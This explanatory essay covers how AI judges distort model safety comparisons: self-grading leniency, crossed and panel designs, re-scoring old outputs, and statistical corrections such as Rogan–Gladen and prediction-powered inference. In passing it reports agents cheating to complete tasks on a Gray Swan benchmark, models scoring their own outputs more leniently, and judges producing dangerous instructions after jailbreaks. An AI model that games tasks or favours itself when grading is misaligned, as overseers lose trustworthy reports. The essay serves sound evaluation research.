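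A judge's reasoning setting can also affect its performance. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, tested judges on 2,904 AI coding sessions with planted failures, such as exposed passwords. A high reasoning setting substantially improved small and mid-sized judges but not the most capable ones. Some judges also gave consistently harsher severity scores than others, so a threshold chosen for one judge may not suit another.

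Even the program that reads the judge's verdicts can affect the score. Weng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge 300 records but could use only 245, because their program could not read the other 55 verdicts. Suppose 20% of the readable verdicts were "unsafe". Counting the unreadable ones as "safe" would lower the reported unsafe rate to about 16%. Weng and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a "Judge Card" with the model version, audit date, number of reruns, output format and rule for reading verdicts, alongside the results of the rewording test.

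### Why self-grading cannot separate the effects

A simple model of a reported score adds four parts:

score of subject i from judge j = average + subjectᵢ + judgeⱼ + self-grading term (only if i = j)

The subject part is how far a model's unsafe rate is above or below the average. The judge part is how much a judge's strictness shifts all its scores. The self-grading term is the extra shift when a model scores its own outputs. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends statistical models of this general kind because they can estimate the judge's and the subject's contributions at the same time.

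In an invented example, models X, Y and Z have true unsafe rates of 20%, 15% and 10%. As a judge, X lowers every measured rate by 4 points, Y leaves it unchanged and Z raises it by 4. Each model also lowers its own rate by a further 3 points. When each model grades itself, the measured rates are 13% for X (20 − 4 − 3), 12% for Y and 11% for Z. The true ten-point gap between X and Z shrinks to two points.

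The three reported numbers also fit very different explanations. The table gives three of them, all with the same 3-point self-grading discount.

| Explanation | True unsafe rates (X, Y, Z) | Judges' shifts (X, Y, Z) | Self-graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z is the safest | 20, 15, 10 | −4, 0, +4 | 13, 12, 11 |
| All are equally safe | 15, 15, 15 | +1, 0, −1 | 13, 12, 11 |
| X is the safest | 10, 15, 20 | +6, 0, −6 | 13, 12, 11 |

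More prompts would make the three scores more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations. Adding models doesn't help either, because self-grading produces only n scores for n models, while the formula has 2n unknowns: the average, n − 1 differences between subjects, n − 1 differences between judges, and the self-grading term.

Self-grading can still be useful when the goal isn't to compare models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks Claude to assess the safety of each conversation straight after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessments improve with each new model, which helps catch misuse but would distort a comparison of flag rates. If Fable 5's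 successor caught 90% of such conversations, the flag rate would rise even if users behaved exactly as before.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every judge scores every subject's outputs, as SpecEval did with its three main models. All the judges read the same stored outputs, so the subjects don't have to produce new ones. With 1,000 outputs per model, crossing three models takes 9,000 verdicts instead of 3,000. The table gives the scores for X, Y and Z, with self-graded scores in bold.

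| Subject | X as judge | Y as judge | Z as judge | Average of all three | Average without its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (truly 20%) | **13** | 20 | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| Y (truly 15%) | 11 | **12** | 19 | 14 | 15 |
| Z (truly 10%) | 6 | 10 | **11** | 9 | 8 |

Averaged across all three judges, the subjects' scores are 19%, 14% and 9%, which recovers the true ten-point gap between X and Z. Every subject faced the same three judges, so the judges' strictness affects each average equally. A 3-point discount on one of the three scores makes each average one point too low.

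The same table also gives the other parts of the formula. The judges' column averages are 10, 14 and 18, which recovers the four-point steps in their strictness. The self-graded scores average 12 and the others average 15, so the self-grading term is −3.

Leaving out each model's verdict on itself makes the comparison worse here. The averages become 22%, 15% and 8%, and the gap between X and Z grows to 14 points, because X loses its most lenient judge and Z loses its strictest. X and Z therefore no longer have the same judges.

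A tester who distrusts self-graded scores can compare each pair of models using a judge that is neither of them. Y gives X 20% and Z 10%, the correct gap of ten points. Z's scores for X and Y differ by the correct five points, as do X's scores for Y and Z.

### Unequal leniency and errors that do not add up

The full averages recovered the true gap because all three models were equally lenient with themselves. Suppose instead that X takes nothing off its own score, Y takes off 3 points and Z takes off 6. The averages become 20%, 14% and 8%, and the gap between X and Z is 12 points instead of the true 10. The distortion is the difference in leniency divided by the number of judges, so it shrinks as the panel grows. Comparisons that use a third model as the judge are unaffected, but a tester with only two models has to bring in an outside judge.

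A bigger problem is that judging errors don't usually shift every model's score by the same number of points. A judge that misses half of all unsafe outputs misses more of them from a less safe model. Fixed shifts are also impossible at low rates, since no judge can take four points off a true rate of 2%.

Suppose that X, Y and Z have detection rates of 50%, 70% and 90% as judges. All three have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and none favours itself.

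| Subject | X as judge | Y as judge | Z as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (truly 20%) | **14** | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| Y (truly 15%) | 11.75 | **14.75** | 17.75 | 14.75 |
| Z (truly 10%) | 9.5 | 11.5 | **13.5** | 11.5 |

The averages are in the right order, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. The self-graded scores average 14.1 and the others 15.1, so under the additive formula, models would appear to take one point off their own scores, although none does. This false sign of leniency appears because the best judge is also the safest model, so its own outputs contain the least for it to detect.

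Using a third model as the judge has a different drawback here, which is that different judges shrink the gaps by different amounts. The true gap is five points both between X and Y and between Y and Z, but Z scores X and Y 4.25 points apart, while X scores Y and Z only 2.25 points apart.

A better statistical model can reduce these problems. The models that UK AISI recommends can put the sum on a scale such as log-odds, which keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%. The regression by Jain and colleagues has separate detection and false-alarm rates for each judge, which fits this example exactly, but it would need an extra term for self-grading. A 3×3 table has nine scores and the additive formula has six unknowns, so a tester can also check how well the formula fits. A poor fit would suggest that some judges treat some subjects differently.

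Detecting an error that all the judges share requires human labels, because no analysis of the table can reveal it. If every judge in the first example also missed four points' worth of Z's unsafe outputs because of Z's writing style, Z would look four points safer than it is.

### Judges from uninvolved developers

A cheaper design uses one judge from a company that made none of the subjects. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, from August 2026, used this design with 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. The subjects were two models from OpenAI, two from Google and one from DeepSeek, and the judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. This design rules out self-grading and favouritism towards models from the judge's own developer.

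Using the same judge for every subject model doesn't ensure that it makes the same mistakes on each one. The judge agreed well with a human annotator in English (a kappa of 0.92), Chinese (0.82) and a mixture of the two (0.81). That supports comparisons between languages, but a comparison between models depends on the judge's errors on each model. The 185 labelled responses average only 37 per model, too few to detect a modest difference in error rates.

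The researchers also had GPT-4o score 250 of the responses, 50 from each subject. GPT-4o was one of the subjects, so a fifth of these responses were its own, and another fifth came from a smaller version of it. The two judges flagged 21 and 19 responses and agreed on 95.2% of the labels. These figures imply that they had only 14 flagged responses in common.

Even with a neutral judge, the wording of the requests could still change the ranking. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate on the original requests, at 18.9%. When the requests were rephrased as indirect or hypothetical questions, its rate fell to 6.8%, the second lowest of the five models.

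Neutral judges are also hard to find for a broad comparison. If the subjects include models from every leading developer, a judge from another company will probably be less capable than many of them and may miss harm that takes expertise to recognise.

### Panels and hidden authorship

Using a panel of judges reduces the influence of any one judge, provided the same panel scores every subject. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade publication article, summarises advice on auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends running at least two different models on the same output and watching for divergence. This can reveal that one judge has changed, but not which judge is right, and it misses errors that the judges share.

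Google also suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise scores on the other criteria. The evidence is mixed, since Dev and colleagues found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria did worse than using a single rubric.

Other designs hide the source of each output. In *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, Martin (2026) describes Anthropic's guidance for developers who test their own applications. When there is an earlier version, the judge sees both versions' outputs in random order, without labels showing which is older, and picks the better one. Martin adds that the judge should not be the model under test.

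Hiding the author from the judge removes the effect of authorship labels that Chae and colleagues measured, but the writing style remains, so a judge may still favour text that is familiar to it. The judge's general strictness also remains, which matters little when the same judge compares two outputs side by side but a great deal when different judges score different models.

### Re-scoring old outputs after a change of judge

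A developer that replaces its judge can re-score older models' stored outputs, but how far back it goes matters. Suppose X, Y and Z are three generations of its model, with the same true rates as before. The old judge, with a 50% detection rate, scores X and Y, and the new judge, with a 90% detection rate, scores Y and Z. Both have a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Model | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
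| X (truly 20%) | 14% | not re-scored |
| Y (truly 15%) | 11.75% | 17.75% |
| Z (truly 10%) | not scored | 13.5% |

The true improvement was five points both times, but the measured improvement nearly doubled, from 2.25 points to 4.25, even though each comparison between neighbouring generations uses a single judge. If the company also re-scored X with the new judge, X would get 22% and the two measured improvements would be equal.

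The developer also needs to check that the new judge is as accurate on old outputs as on new ones. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the retrained judges were often less accurate on old outputs than on new ones.

Stored outputs are also of little use if the prompts have changed. Developers often replace prompts that their models have learned to handle, and Martin warns against choosing new ones just because the current model fails them. The next model will probably have different weaknesses, so it may look safer on those prompts even if it isn't safer overall. Martin instead recommends choosing cases that a person considers hard for reasons they can explain.

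### How current comparisons do it

*HELM Safety*, a November 2024 Stanford project by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, ran 24 models from many developers on the same five safety benchmarks. Most of these models had no comparable scores before then. Thirteen had no published result on any of the five benchmarks, and only three had an up-to-date result on HarmBench. Language models scored the answers on four of the benchmarks, while the fifth, on social bias, was multiple choice and needed no judge.

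HELM Safety put every model through the same procedure, which is the main strength of a fixed-judge design. But its results for a benchmark are not interchangeable with results published elsewhere under that benchmark's name. For example, its version of HarmBench has 321 prompts, compared with 510 harmful behaviours in the original. Its first set of models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now mainly of historical interest.

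Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, runs new releases on benchmarks it writes itself and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data and a newer model can't score well just because it has already seen them.

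Some gaps between models are too large to be explained by a fair amount of judging error. On a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. For false alarms alone to explain that gap, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about seven percentage points higher on Neon's runs than on Astra's. Other gaps are much smaller. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 2.3% of the time against GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% against Astra. A false-alarm rate one percentage point higher on Sol's answers could explain that difference.

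The tracker's chemical and biological tests each cover 54 models. Scores stay comparable over time only if Gray Swan keeps both the judge and its settings fixed, or re-scores older conversations whenever it changes either one.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks, and it rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. That balance could limit the effect of one kind of judging error. If a judge mistakes a model's cautious answers for refusals, the model's score rises on harmful requests but falls on harmless ones. The two errors would cancel exactly only by chance, and only if the same judge scored both kinds of request.

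Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations*, state that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". They add that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. By that standard, Anthropic's most convincing comparisons are those for which it reran older models, as it did for the automated-hacker test in its Fable 5.1 card.

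## How much human labelling does a corrected comparison need?

To correct a comparison for the judge's mistakes, people have to label a sample of each model's outputs. In the earlier example of models A and B, they would need to label several hundred outputs per model, and when unsafe outputs are rare, they may need to label thousands.

### Undoing the judge's errors

A tester who knows the judge's detection rate (TPR) and false-alarm rate (FPR) can work backwards from the reported rate R to the true rate α. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the earlier formula gives R − FPR = (TPR − FPR) × α, so

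α = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen introduced this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

In the self-grading example, A reported 14% with a detection rate of 50%, and B reported 17.75% with a detection rate of 90%. Both had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The correction recovers the true rates:

- **Model A:** (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%
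- **Model B:** (0.1775 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.1275 / 0.85 = 15%

In practice, testers have to estimate the error rates, and a small sample can make the corrected result unreliable. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that had checked the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. That one false positive lowered the corrected estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%.

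### Separate error rates for each model

If the tester pooled the labels for A and B and used the average detection rate, 70%, for both, the corrected rates would be 13.8% for A and 19.6% for B. B would still look less safe, by a wider margin than before the correction.

Error rates measured on other models' outputs don't help if a judge is more lenient on its own outputs. In the earlier variant where B caught only 60% of its own unsafe outputs, correcting its reported unsafe rate of 13.25% with its 90% catch rate for other models would give 9.7% instead of the true 15%.

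*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case of this problem. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

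If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the tester can rank the models without human labels. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that yes-or-no verdicts are then enough to recover the correct order, though not each model's true rate. With three or more score levels, even the order can be impossible to recover.

Checking that assumption also takes labels. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, calculates that distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 292 truly negative (here, safe) outputs from each group.

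### When the correction breaks down

Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the reported rate. A one-point error in R becomes 1.2 points for judge B and 2.2 for judge A. For a judge that flags 15% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones, the same error becomes ten points. If a judge flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often, the formula divides by zero, and the verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

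Poor estimates can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI systems recommend items that exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the correction relied on only three labelled examples of a missing item, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the correction raised 30 of 35 accuracy figures above 100%.

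Safety tests with few unsafe outputs are especially likely to produce a negative corrected rate. For example, if a judge flags 0.5% of a model's responses, and a check of 100 safe responses finds one false alarm (1%), the corrected unsafe rate is below zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that avoids the division. The tester averages the judge's verdicts over all outputs, counting 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. People then label a random sample of the same outputs, and the tester adds the average difference between their labels and the judge's:

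estimate of α = (judge's average on all outputs) + (average of human label − judge's label in the sample)

The table shows the expected result if people label 400 outputs from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to people | 80 | 60 |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 56 | 71 |
| Average difference, human minus judge | +6 points | −2.75 points |
| Judge's rate on all outputs | 14% | 17.75% |
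| Corrected rate | 20% | 15% |

The human labels alone would also average 20% and 15%, but using the judge as well reduces the scatter around those averages. If the sample of A's outputs happened to contain 90 unsafe ones instead of 80, the judge would probably flag more outputs too, so the difference between the human and judge counts would change less than the human count.

The sample has to include outputs the judge labelled safe, because any harm it missed is among them. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that medical researchers often confirm only positive results. If people checked only the flagged outputs here, they would confirm 40 of A's 56 flags and 54 of B's 71. The "corrected" rates would be 10% for A and 13.5% for B, so B, the safer model, would still look worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected its attack success rates in this way.

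A sample made up mostly of difficult cases is useful for finding failures, but it can give a misleading correction for the full test. Crayton tested an automated scorer that checks whether models make false claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1 score was 0.67 on a sample weighted towards difficult responses and 0.92 on a balanced one.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample with the same mix of outputs as the full test, but the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because testers often reuse an old labelled set in which unsafe outputs are more or less common than in the new test.

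### How many labels the judge saves

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of whatever the tester averages. With human labels alone, that variance is α × (1 − α). With prediction-powered inference and an unlimited number of judged outputs, it is the variance of the human-minus-judge difference. This difference is +1 for a missed unsafe output, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two agree. Its variance is therefore the share of outputs the judge gets wrong, minus the square of the average difference:

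variance = α × (1 − TPR) + (1 − α) × FPR − (R − α)²

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unsafe outputs | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.1000 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.0150 |
| False alarms | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.0400 | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 |
| Squared average difference | 0.06² = 0.0036 | 0.0275² = 0.0008 |
| Variance with the judge | 0.1364 | 0.0567 |
| Variance with human labels alone | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.1600 | 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 |
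| Labels needed, compared with human labels alone | 85% | 45% |

The stronger judge cuts the human labelling by about 55%, and the weaker one by about 15%.

A tuned version of the method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. The saving then equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which is 27% for A and 63% for B.

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the correction always has a higher variance when both methods use the same random sample. Compared with using human labels alone, it would still need 42% fewer labels for B, but 2.7 times as many for A.

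The Rogan–Gladen correction usually needs more human labels than an example from Lee and colleagues suggests. In that example, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge's reported rate is 30%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. If the same judge reported 50%, the corrected rate would be 33%, and 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 880 labels, compared with 340 if the tester ignored the judge and used only human labels.

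### Planning a comparison

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn these variances into sample sizes. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labels per model is

n = (variance for A + variance for B) × (2.8 / Δ)²

The table applies this formula to the running example and to the version with unsafe rates ten times lower. It assumes unlimited judged outputs and separate random samples of equal size from each model.

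| True rates | Judge | Human labels alone | Untuned method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | each model grades itself | 900 | 610 | 520 |
| 20% and 15% | shared: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 900 | 370 | 310 |
| 2% and 1.5% | shared: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 10,800 | 30,500 | 8,600 |
| 2% and 1.5% | shared: 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10,800 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

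Replacing self-grading with the stronger shared judge cuts the labels needed by about 40%. But when unsafe outputs are rare, the same judge saves few labels. The untuned method is then worse than ignoring the judge, because people spend most of their effort measuring false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% solves this problem.

Testers can often reduce the number of labels they need by labelling both models' answers to the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the estimated difference between their failure rates varies less than it would with separate samples.

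Crayton shows that too few labels can leave a corrected comparison too uncertain to establish the direction of an effect. Insisting that an invented thing was real and asking for a confident answer raised the rate of false claims by 11.3 points compared with a neutral prompt, according to the scorer. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on 48 labelled responses per prompt type reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling 300 matched pairs directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The reference labels came from another AI model, so this tests the statistics but not human labelling.

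### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, ask how much human labelling any correction could save. They assume that human labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased, meaning right on average. The correction can use any number of the judge's verdicts but no other information about the prompts.

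Under these assumptions, no method beats the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's own score, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the maximum reduction factor rises in proportion, so a judge with half as many mistakes could cut the labels needed to a quarter.

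Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by using one model's answers in place of the answer key. The possible saving in human labels stayed below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below half when GPT-4 replaced expert judges of chatbot answers. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving, but it exceeded half only for models weaker than the judge. These models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age.

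In a knowledge test, the judge and the tested model do much the same task, so comparing their scores is a fair way to tell which is more capable. But judging safety is a different task from behaving safely. A simple model can refuse every request for help with a chemical weapon without being able to tell whether someone else's instructions for making one would work. A judge may recognise dangerous instructions and still write them itself after a jailbreak.

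In a safety test, the tested model's score is the share of its outputs that are safe. A judge that labelled every output safe would have the same accuracy. The theorem's condition therefore means that the judge is no more accurate than one that never flags anything. The condition does not depend on which model is more capable.

This condition is easy to meet when the tested model is very safe. In the table's third row, the shared judge is right about 95% of A's outputs, but labelling everything safe would be right 98% of the time, so the limit applies and the tuned method saves only 23% of the labels for A. In the second row, the same judge is right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for labelling everything safe, and the tuned method saves 67%. If a model is safe 99.5% of the time, a judge would need an accuracy above 99.5% to save more than half of the labels.

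### Reporting a corrected result

A valid interval has to include the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample as well as from the test itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that reports also state which correction they used, how many human labels it used, and whether it used the same labels for every model. Reports should give the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals. If TPR − FPR is small, or differs clearly between the models, the report should make a weaker claim rather than choose the method that gives the most favourable result.

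Even a careful correction can go wrong with a poor judge. In the biology case, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not include the true value.

Some developers only need to show that a model's unsafe rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into one for the reported rate, then tighten it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If the limit is 25%, a model at the limit would get a reported rate of 26.25% from a judge that flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones. If people had labelled only 100 outputs, 15 of them unsafe, and the judge had scored 10,000, the reported rate would have to be below about 22% to pass. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually certified safe models more often,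 but this approach shows the tester which of the judge's error rates is making certification harder.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods correct the judge towards the human labels, so they can't remove errors in those labels. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human verdicts as the truth. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for safety, where people often disagree, as Afrasyab's two clinicians did.

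Human errors distort a comparison most when they are more common for one model than for the other. A stronger model may write harmful code or chemistry that only a specialist would recognise. Suppose 20% of A's outputs and 15% of B's are unsafe, and reviewers catch 95% of A's unsafe outputs but only 70% of B's, with no false alarms. They would report 19% for A and 10.5% for B, a gap of 8.5 points instead of five. More labels from the same reviewers would reduce the uncertainty in that estimate but not correct the error. There is little direct evidence on how quickly human labels get worse as models improve, so the 70% is only an illustration.

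High agreement between labellers does not rule out such errors. The two AI models that supplied reference labels for Crayton agreed on 94 of 96 responses in one check. Yet on the 300 matched pairs, the estimated effect of the insistent prompt was 7.0 points with one model's labels and 10.7 with the other's.

The labelling procedure can also introduce errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the judge's verdict before they gave their own, which may have drawn them towards it. If so, the judge looks more accurate than it is, and the correction is too small. Hiding the judge's verdict and the tested model's name from labellers avoids the most obvious influences.

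Specialists can also check a random sample of the ordinary reviewers' labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any imperfect labeller, including crowdworkers. A tester can therefore treat the reviewers as another judge and use the specialists' labels to correct theirs. The same limit applies. If the reviewers are no more accurate than someone who calls everything safe, their labels can at best halve the number of labels the specialists must provide.
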